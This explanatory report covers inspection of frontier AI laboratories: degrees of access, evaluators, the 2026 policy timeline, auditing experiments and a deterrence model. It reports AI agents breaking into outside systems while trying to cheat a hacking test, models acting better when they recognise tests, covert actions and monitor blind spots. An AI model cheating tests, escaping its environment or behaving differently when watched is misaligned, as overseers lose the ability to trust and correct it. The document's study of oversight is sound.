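# Government inspection of AI laboratories: access to designs, inspectors on site, and why firms resist

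## What inspectors would see in an AI laboratory, and how the demand arose

In a government inspection of an AI laboratory, public officials or people acting under their authority examine how a company builds and uses the most capable AI systems. The companies concerned, called frontier developers, are the few that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Inspection can be as light as a request for documents or as heavy as a resident inspector, a government official whose permanent workplace is the inspected site, as is usual at American nuclear power plants. Inspection of AI laboratories became a subject of practical negotiation during 2026, after models from more than one company broke into outside computer systems during tests. Supporters want someone to watch a model being built because the finished product shows so little about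 how it was built. Companies object that inspection exposes trade secrets, gives spies another way in and gives governments leverage over their business.

### How a company makes a frontier model

A model of this kind consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, which is the plan for calculating an output from an input. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer's training code, running on many thousands of specialised chips, gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The code repeats this over trillions of fragments, for weeks or months, and periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

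A model develops its abilities during training instead of having them programmed in, and nobody can determine them by reading the finished weights. An AI inspector therefore has no equivalent of the plan that a reactor inspector can check against the pipework, so the record of how training went matters much more.

Further training makes the raw predictor useful. Staff first supply examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and a grader scores each attempt. The training code then strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that scored well, including fooling the grader if that scored well.

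Before a company releases a model, its own staff may use it for some time to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. During this period, other teams test the model, add safeguards and write up the results. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade Research told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

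### The parts of a model as objects of inspection

A laboratory's designs, the AI counterpart of an engineer's schematics, include files that a thief could copy and ideas that an employee could carry away in his head. The estimates below of what each would be worth to a rival are rough.

| Part | What it would tell an inspector | What it would be worth to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers the model learned | How the model behaves with its safeguards off, and what goes on inside it as it works | The most: anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without paying to train it |
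| Architecture: the plan of the calculation | How the model arrives at an output, and how much of that process people can monitor | High: a good idea may fit on a page and make the rival's next model cheaper or stronger |
| Training code and methods | Which behaviour the training rewarded, and whether it could have rewarded cheating | High: the rival can reuse the recipe |
| Data: texts, practice tasks, graders | Whether hazardous material went in, and whether the model had seen the test questions | Considerable, since good tasks and graders are slow and costly to make |
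| Checkpoints | When an ability or a bad habit first appeared | Close to that of the final weights, if the checkpoint is a late one |
| Activity logs: records of what models did in tests and internal use | Whether a model tried something forbidden, and whether anyone noticed | Modest, though logs give away current projects |
| Safety documents: risk assessments, test results, incident records | What the company knew, and why it went ahead | Small for a competitor, larger for an attacker looking for weak safeguards |

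The information companies withhold fits this ranking fairly well. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic keeps its architecture from even its most trusted outside evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Anthropic's published risk reports on its models leave out sensitive details of its training methods.

Inspections are hard to design because some of the information inspectors need is also what laboratories want to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings between laboratories and evaluators, who said that what a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Training methods are the clearest example. An inspector who wants to know whether training taught a model to cheat has to see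 how it was trained, and a rival would want the same information.

### Four degrees of access

The lightest form of access is documents on request. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, has worked this way with Anthropic. For its review of the company's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received an unredacted copy, a draft of an internal critique by Anthropic's own staff, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) later reviewed Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, again using non-public material, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. Documents can therefore be enough to expose a weak argument, though METR's finding does not mean that the risk was high. They are much less help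 in finding things that nobody at the company wrote down or thought to hand over.

Remote testing needs no access to the company's premises. Testers usually have black-box access, which lets them only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access, which lets them examine or alter the weights and internal activity, is rarer because it comes close to handing over the model. Time is often a tighter limit than access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but that it got four, NPR reported. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

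Remote tests do find problems. OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, told it on 3 August 2026 that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine hacking test. The institute had been running that test on mock networks since 25 July.

In a visit, an outsider enters the laboratory for a limited time and a set purpose. There are few clear examples in AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* partly resembled a visit. It assessed the risks from AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over a single month. Investigations after an incident might also count. METR's proposed method for these includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the model's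 behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The most intensive form of inspection is a permanent presence on site. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), committed his company to a version of this with embedded evaluators, who are private outside assessors working inside a developer under a contract with it. He promised them "employee-like access", meaning access to systems, staff and documents comparable to what an employee doing similar safety work has. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes the plan as giving them desks and access badges. Some later arrangements are temporary. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that the team Apollo Research, another evaluator, is placing inside OpenAI will stay four months.

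An outsider's location does not determine what he is allowed to examine, so these four are not levels that each include the ones below. Someone who works in the building but has no access to the weights may learn less about a model than a remote tester who can examine its internal activity.

### Who the outsider is

Inspectors, auditors and evaluators differ in who appoints them and who can dismiss them, though people often use the terms interchangeably in public discussion.

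A government official answers to the state and, if a statute says so, can demand entry and records. Officials already test AI models, but so far mostly with the companies' consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release, as FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still works through voluntary agreements, as Hatheway (2026) noted in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Anthropic credits CAISI and its British counterpart with materially improving the security of Anthropic's systems, but an agency that relies on voluntary agreements cannot compel a company to give it access.

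A licensed auditor is a private firm that the government has approved. The company under audit may hire and pay the firm, but the government decides who qualifies and can withdraw the licence. For now, licensed auditors exist mainly in laws and proposals. California has passed laws on standards for "independent verification organizations" and on a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license such firms, whereas Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuseonx, contrasts the two approaches.

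An evaluator under contract has only the rights the company grants. Nearly all the arrangements of 2026 work this way, including those with METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Accenture's AI business, Faculty. The company picks the evaluator, negotiates what they may see, and need not invite them back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful so that companies will let them back in.

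Amodei compared the plans to embed inspectors in AI laboratories to the supervision of large banks, where supervisors work on site. This favourite analogy is rather loose, because bank supervisors are officials or answer to officials, and a bank cannot decline to renew their appointments. Clubic noted that Anthropic itself concedes the parallel is imperfect.

No public report describes a government keeping its own staff permanently inside an AI laboratory. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no secret arrangement exists, and it is also weak evidence about China, where outsiders know much less about what happens inside laboratories. For the United States, it is consistent with everything else on record. The federal testing centre relies on consent, and the agreement the White House reached with the industry in September establishes no common government-appointed auditor, according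 to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

### How the demand grew in 2026

- On 4 May *The New York Times* reported that the Trump administration was considering a working group on government vetting of new models before release, according to Hatheway.
- In June the president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, as the law firm's account in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) records.
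- The same month Amodei called for mandatory testing by outsiders and for an agency with the power to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported.
- In July OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a hacking test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- By 23 July members of the House had answered with a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported.
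- On the same day the FRONTIER Act, with its audits and transparency reports, became public, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.
- On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents of its own, in which its Claude models had got from test environments into the systems of outside organisations.
- On 12 September Amodei published his essay with the promise of embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.
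- On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported.
- On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space and internal access at the company, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.
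- On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by the count that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give.
- On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which thezvi welcomed while judging that they fell short of Altman's pledge.
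- Later in the autumn Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation.
- By 4 December the leading proposals for the incoming Congress included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, though lawmakers had reached no consensus, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

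In June the White House had government reviewers in mind, but by the end of September it had endorsed auditors that the companies would hire themselves. Crowell & Moring read this as a reversal, towards what the president called "self-policing". The new Congress may reverse the policy again, but Trump will still be president, and congressional leaders have not decided who should examine the companies.

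Polls are only a loose guide to public views on inspection. In a September poll cited by AP, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI had been developing too fast, and about three in four Californians told the Carnegie Endowment in the spring that government should require testing of advanced models. Support for required testing does not necessarily mean support for government inspectors based in the laboratories.

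Advocates of regulation argue that leaving safety to the companies is an unacceptable risk, especially as AI systems do more work on their own and people can see less of their reasoning. The companies fear that outsiders on site will pass proprietary information to rivals, Reuters reported, and Trump resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition.

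## What access to designs reveals that outside testing misses

The main argument for access to designs is that a company knows more about its model than a regulator does. By the time the company releases a model, its staff have worked with it for months. They know what data it was trained on, which behaviour the graders rewarded, which tests it failed during development and what it did when colleagues used it on the company's own code. A regulator knows only what the company chose to write down and hand over, and what a few days of testing turned up.

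Publishing more would not close the gap by itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. It accepts that many of the missing details should stay confidential, so it proposes that auditors read the confidential material and publish only their conclusions. Several of its authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment or hope to. Nobody has settled how much of the confidential material an auditor should see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

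### What each record can answer

A checkpoint lets an inspector rerun a test on the model as it was earlier in training. The most useful comparison is probably between copies from before and after safety training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that safety training can suppress the expression of a misaligned goal without removing what causes it. If the earlier copy will plan a cyberattack and the later one declines, the later copy probably still has the ability, and the inspector can test how much effort it takes to bring it back out. Someone who can only query the finished model sees the refusal and has to guess whether the ability remains.

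Training data helps an inspector judge whether a company's test scores are meaningful. If the data included the test questions, the model may be reciting the answers. An inspector with the data can search it for exact copies of the questions. Without the data, auditors must infer contamination from the model's behaviour, and the accurate methods have needed partial internal access. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box method that needs about a third as many queries as sampling positions in the text uniformly, and tries it on closed commercial models. The method is useful when a company refuses to open its data, but auditors are still inferring something the company could look up.

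By examining the rewards used in training, an inspector can see whether the company taught the model its bad habit. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, an inspector would want to know whether earlier training tasks had given high marks for similar shortcuts. If they had, and the company fixes the test but not the rewards, the habit will probably return.

A model's internal activity consists of activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Activations may carry information that the model's written output omits, such as that it is being tested or that its answer is false. The tools for interpreting them are immature.

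Logs show how often a model did something when nobody was testing it. They also show whether an alarm went off, how long it took someone to read it, and what that person did. Investigators may have little other evidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

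Source code shows which components make up the product. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outside tester cannot study input and output filters separately from the model they surround. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents. If the refusal comes from a filter, anyone who steals the weights gets a model that does not refuse, and an employee using an internal version may get one too.

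### How many tests it takes to see something rare

Logs are valuable largely because a tester needs many runs to find rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, and a tester tries it n times. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one case, the tester must reduce that chance to 0.05, which takes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs. For small p, n is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

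The tester therefore needs about 300,000 runs to test for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs. SecureBio had four working days with OpenAI's Astra, which would mean 75,000 runs a day. A tester could manage that with short questions. If each run takes an agent an hour, the tester would need more than 3,000 copies of the agent running around the clock.

Suppose the developer's staff have already run the model 30 million times internally. At the same rate, the logs contain about 300 cases of the behaviour. An inspector can study those cases without having to provoke the behaviour again, and can start to see what triggers it.

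A tester who sees no misbehaviour in 10,000 runs can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about three in 10,000. A rate just under that would still produce about 9,000 cases in 30 million runs.

The comparison overstates the value of logs in some respects. Someone still has to find the 300 cases. If an automated monitor catches all of them but also flags one harmless run in 1,000, it raises 30,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a hundred is real. The cases may not be independent, since all 300 could stem from one badly worded instruction that an engineer reused for a month. Logs also cover only situations that came up at the company, which may include few of the requests that criminals will make after release.

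Good testers look where they expect trouble rather than trying inputs at random. White-box access helps with this too. Casper and colleagues explain that searching for inputs that make a model fail is more efficient with methods that use the model's internal calculations than with methods that use only its outputs. The figure of 300,000 applies to a tester with no idea where to look, as is usual when nobody has seen the behaviour before.

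### When the model recognises the test

A worse weakness of the calculation is its assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Recent models often write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

If a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, the number of runs the tester needs rises to 3 / (p(1 − r)). The 300,000 runs become three million if the model recognises nine tests in ten, and no number of runs is enough if it recognises all of them.

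Real models are less extreme than that. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. Inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The original test therefore detected the misbehaviour but understated its rate by nearly half. This result comes from one model, now old, in tests designed to tempt it, and the size of the effect could be quite different in other models. A tester with only ordinary black-box access could not have run the experiment, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

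Reading a model's written reasoning can miss signs that it is aware of being evaluated. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unverbalised evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for verbalised awareness. Anthropic later used a different tool and measured unverbalised awareness at 16 per cent. These figures deserve some caution because they vary so much between tools and nobody can independently check what a model registered. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, it found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour.

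Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to whatever the company's own evaluations relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo earns its income from evaluations and would benefit from such a rule, but the rule is still sensible. It ties outsiders' access to what the company itself needed to reach its conclusion, and it avoids an argument about how much access is enough in general.

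Models' written reasoning may become less informative. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming on tests comes from reading that reasoning, and competition may push developers towards designs that no longer reason in readable text. Logs of real work help somewhat, because a model has less reason to suspect a test. Even if it mistakes the work for a test, the log shows what it did when the consequences were real.

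### Measuring what extra access buys

In 2024 the dispute over access was mostly about principle. The known voluntary audits of leading models then relied on black-box access, supplemented by little more than the summaries companies publish. Casper and colleagues argued that there are far too many possible inputs to test, that testers' choice of questions biases the results, and that a developer who knows the questions can fix the answers without fixing the model. They wanted auditors to have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, data and internal test results. Companies had been lobbying against wider access. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated.

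In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur defended black-box access as the necessary minimum. They argued that it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit, works on any kind of model and carries fewer of the risks of deeper access. They did not settle when an auditor needs more access.

In a November 2026 paper, Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, tried to answer that question by experiment. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was. They tested many combinations, running each one 64 times, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where two did, an auditor could trade some of one resource for more of another.

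The auditor had three tasks. The first was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. The second was to detect when a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The third, run on four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, was to tell whether a model's reply was a lie. The score for the second and third tasks is the chance that the auditor ranks a random bad case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

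| Task | Seeing further inside | More queries | Larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups (error; lower is better) | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditing network is fairly large | Cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Substituted responses (score) | Adds about 0.19 in all, from a base of 0.50 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
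| Lies (score) | First internal layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

The first row supports companies that would rather let auditors query a model than inspect its internals. How a model treats two groups shows in its outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs doesn't need the internals to measure it.

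A regulator who depends on the company for honest data should worry about the result in the second row. An auditor who saw only the classifier's final decisions did no better than chance at spotting substituted responses, however many queries it made. Seeing the internal activity helped because it is harder for a developer to fake many layers of calculation than to swap one answer. These were tiny classifiers with five inputs each, so the figures won't carry over to a frontier model, though the reasoning might.

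In detecting lies, an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With 3,000 transcripts and the layer, it scored 0.98. The useful layer was the one nearest the output, which suggests that a company might show an auditor that layer alone and keep the others private. This pattern did not hold for the Mistral model, where access to deeper layers kept helping and extra transcripts could make up for missing access.

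Auditing networks did worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had been trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On one new kind, deeper access lowered the score, perhaps because the network had fitted its training examples too closely. Inspectors would face the same difficulty when looking for forms of deception that nobody has catalogued.

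The experiment varied only how much internal activity the auditor saw. It left out training data, weights, internal documents and logs, which Goyal and colleagues say the method could examine later. Nobody has yet measured in the same way how much a month of logs helps an auditor.

### Nobody can read weights like a blueprint

Sceptics can fairly say that "white-box" access reveals less than the name suggests, since nobody can read a model's abilities off its weights. *AuditBench* (2026) offers some support. It compared tools for uncovering hidden behaviour, using 56 models built to exhibit 14 kinds of it. Black-box tools, with software to organise the questioning, did best overall. The raw output of white-box tools was so long and noisy that it needed several rounds of filtering before the investigating AI agents could use it.

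Better tools are appearing. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer questions in plain words about another model's internal activity. On three tests in which a model kept a secret, this method beat the earlier white-box methods, in one case by 59 per cent to 52. It matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of the tests. In the strongest black-box method, researchers simply started a sentence such as "The secret is..." and had the model complete it.

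An inspector should not expect white-box access to outperform good questioning every time. That objection concerns reading the weights, though, and their main use is in experiments. With the weights, an inspector can suppress the signals of evaluation awareness and repeat a test, or train the model a little further to see whether an ability returns. In an earlier exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The exercise doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, and the data may well have mattered more.

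### Access produces evidence only for a stated claim

Another objection is that access alone does not produce evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) puts it. An evaluator can have a desk at the lab and a full set of passwords and still learn nothing about whether the model is safe. A review of 445 AI evaluations found that papers often left concepts undefined, scored results poorly and claimed more than they had shown, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, which reported the findings before the review was published. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to generalize from test results to other settings.

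The usual remedy is to ask what someone is claiming, what the test measured, and whether that measurement supports the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends this to policymakers, and Batalis (2026), drawing on her training in biology, takes much the same approach in *What Did We Actually Measure?*. In the sampling example, the company claims that its model conceals its actions in fewer than one run in 100,000. Before anyone opens the logs, the company and the inspector would settle what counts as concealment, which runs to count, which monitor will search them, and how often that monitor misses a case. Without those decisions, an inspector with 30 million runs to choose from can find something to support almost any conclusion.

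The seven questions agreed in advance for METR's investigation may have given it focus, but they also limited what it could examine. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process in which auditors choose their own measures and can widen the scope when something unexpected turns up, which seems about right. They also grade audits by how much the auditor must rely on the company's word, and they say that the top two of their four levels, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. A regulator with generous access would therefore still have to trust the company to some extent.

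### What inspectors could do without

Training algorithms are commercially valuable but may be the least useful thing for an inspector to see. An inspector can learn almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous from a technique that made it 20 per cent cheaper to train. Even some advocates of intensive supervision expect to exempt these algorithms.

Inspectors can mostly do without a firm's training algorithms if the term means only the mathematics of efficiency. If it also covers the rewards used in training, inspectors need to see those, because rewarding a model for reasoning that merely looks innocent could teach it to hide its intentions. The firm can keep the rest secret. The two are not always easy to separate, since a change of architecture made for speed can also make a model's reasoning unreadable. In that case the inspector needs to know that the change happened and how it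 affected monitoring, but probably not the details.

Four researchers at the company Martian make a more radical suggestion in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025). A developer could keep its frontier model closed, but within one to three months of deploying it would have to publish a small "analog" that anyone could study. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights and be trained on the same data towards the same objectives, partly using the large model's outputs. The researchers estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759, about 0.1 per cent of the budget for training a frontier model.

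Their case depends on findings from small models carrying over to large ones. In the experiments they cite, researchers switched off a planted harmful behaviour in a small model by adjusting its internal activity. When they translated the adjustment into two larger models, the behaviour went from appearing nearly 100 per cent of the time to under 5 per cent. Other researchers moved adjustments from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

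That is encouraging for anyone developing safety tools, but the proposal would not replace inspection. The models in these transfer experiments are far smaller than frontier systems. The remedy that carried over was for a behaviour the researchers already knew about, whereas an inspector needs to discover behaviours nobody has reported. By design, an analog lacks the large model's full abilities, so it may never attempt the hacking that caused the trouble in 2026. It also comes out after deployment, too late to help inspectors understand months of internal use, and it does not contain the large model's logs. The secrecy argument is also weaker than it looks. Upadhyay and colleagues say that companies could keep their proprietary methods private, yet they ask for the training scripts or equivalent documentation.

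Analogs would be more useful for practice. Inspectors and academics could develop a lie detector on a public analog at little cost, then run it on the full model under controlled conditions, though they would still need to be given access to the full model.

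## What people on site can find that reports and visits miss

A company could send an outside inspector much of what he needs, such as checkpoints, logs, training records and answers to written questions. Placing inspectors on site makes sense only if they learn things there that this material leaves out. The evidence that they do is encouraging but limited, and it comes mainly from two short pilots in 2026.

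### What documents leave out

In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report with different amounts of information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". For the part on automated research, Anthropic also provided extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two parts cover different risks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but METR could hardly have judged the threshold without figures on the pace of research that exist only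 inside the company.

Even then, the reviewers see only what someone at the company decided to hand over. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, make the fullest case for going further. Most of them work at GovAI, a research institute for AI policy. They want outside evaluators to have access similar to an employee's, normally from a desk in the company's offices. They expect the main benefit to be deeper access, because a company that would never send its most sensitive material over the internet may be willing to show it on its own machines in a locked room.

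An evaluator on site can also test the system that the company actually runs. The company could build a copy of its monitoring for a remote tester, but the tester couldn't easily check that it was faithful, and the original keeps changing as staff retrain models and give them new tools. Documents have a similar weakness, because engineers tend to describe the system they meant to build. During its pilot at Anthropic, METR found a flaw that made the monitors much less likely to look at some of the agents' activity. Charnock and colleagues report that METR thought the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

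Inspectors on site can also ask follow-up questions more easily. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1 per cent of internal traffic, yet the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Anyone reading the figure might ask what counts as traffic. An outside reader has to put the question in writing and wait for an answer that several people have approved, while an inspector on site can ask the engineer that afternoon and look at the settings with him.

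Some information is never written down. The AI policy writer Anton Leicht imagines a few outsiders who sit in the company's cafeteria, read its Slack channels, look through logs and ask to talk to executives. He thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions inside the organisation, such as how to set up a training run, and that the time to intervene may come long before a model is ready for testing. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell an evaluator things in conversation that they would not report formally, including worries they have not raised with management. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's people as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

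An evaluator may find it hard to use what he hears in conversations with staff. Under the November agreements, Apollo Research cannot publish a finding based on conversations at OpenAI unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported. It also matters who the evaluator works for. Leicht suspects that if government security experts joined a laboratory's Slack channel, the channel would go quiet, which is one of his reasons for preferring private evaluators. That seems plausible for the first few weeks, but it is hard to say whether it would last. Leicht writes that the Chinese Communist Party already embeds officials this way across most of the industry, but he does not describe how staff behave around them.

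### The months before release

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an AI model can be dangerous before release, while only the company's own staff use it. Rules that require tests before release fit this badly because they treat the model like an ordinary product, which becomes dangerous when customers get it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. They may let it write code on company systems, launch training runs and direct other models. If it misbehaves, customers, journalists and outside researchers won't see it. There is also no obvious date for a test, because staff can change an internal system from week to week without declaring a new version.

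According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause of the Hugging Face break-in was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that this model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI told the investigators that it had never intended the model for production. A rule requiring tests before release would therefore never have applied to it.

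METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of four developers in February and March, which had already concluded that agents in internal use "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on their own without people at the company knowing. "Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications, but METR could not have reached even this conclusion from released models.

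Outsiders can also misjudge how fast a company is progressing. In an 11-week investigation, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three recent unreleased models, whose training ended between July and October. The steady acceleration appears only when the unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

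METR based that work on internal data, staff interviews and informal polls on Slack. In the polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure deserves little weight as a measurement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the work was separate from the company's embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's work therefore supports giving evaluators long and deep access, but not quite stationing them on site.

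Training is also part of this hidden period. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed a configuration error that had made rewards depend partly on the model's private working notes in 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. This could teach the model to hide its intentions. An inspector who hears of the error during the run can at least ask the company to stop and fix it, while a tester who arrives at release sees the model only after training is over.

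### An inspection game

How often an inspector must be on site to deter a firm from breaking the rules depends on what the firm would gain and the penalty it would face. Suppose a firm would gain G by doing something forbidden for a few days, such as running agents without monitors to finish a project ahead of a rival. With probability q, an inspector catches the firm and it pays a penalty F. The firm expects to gain G − qF from cheating and nothing extra from complying, so it cheats whenever G > qF.

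If the gain is $50 million and the penalty is $400 million (both figures are invented), the firm complies only when q is at least 50/400, or 12.5 per cent.

If a strong team makes four one-week visits a year, it is present for 4 weeks out of 52. Say its detection rate, the chance that an inspector who is present notices a given violation, is 80 per cent. Then q = (4/52) × 0.8, or about 6 per cent. The firm expects to pay about $25 million for a gain of $50 million, so it cheats. If a resident inspector is there every week with a detection rate of only 20 per cent, q is 20 per cent, the expected penalty is $80 million, and the firm complies. The resident's detection rate is a quarter of the visiting team's, but he still deters the firm because it cannot wait for him to leave.

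This result depends on several assumptions:

- The firm knows the odds and cares only about its average gain or loss.
- It keeps the gain even if the inspector catches it, and detection always leads to the full penalty.
- The violation fits inside one week and leaves no trace.
- Visits come without warning and are equally likely in any week of the year.

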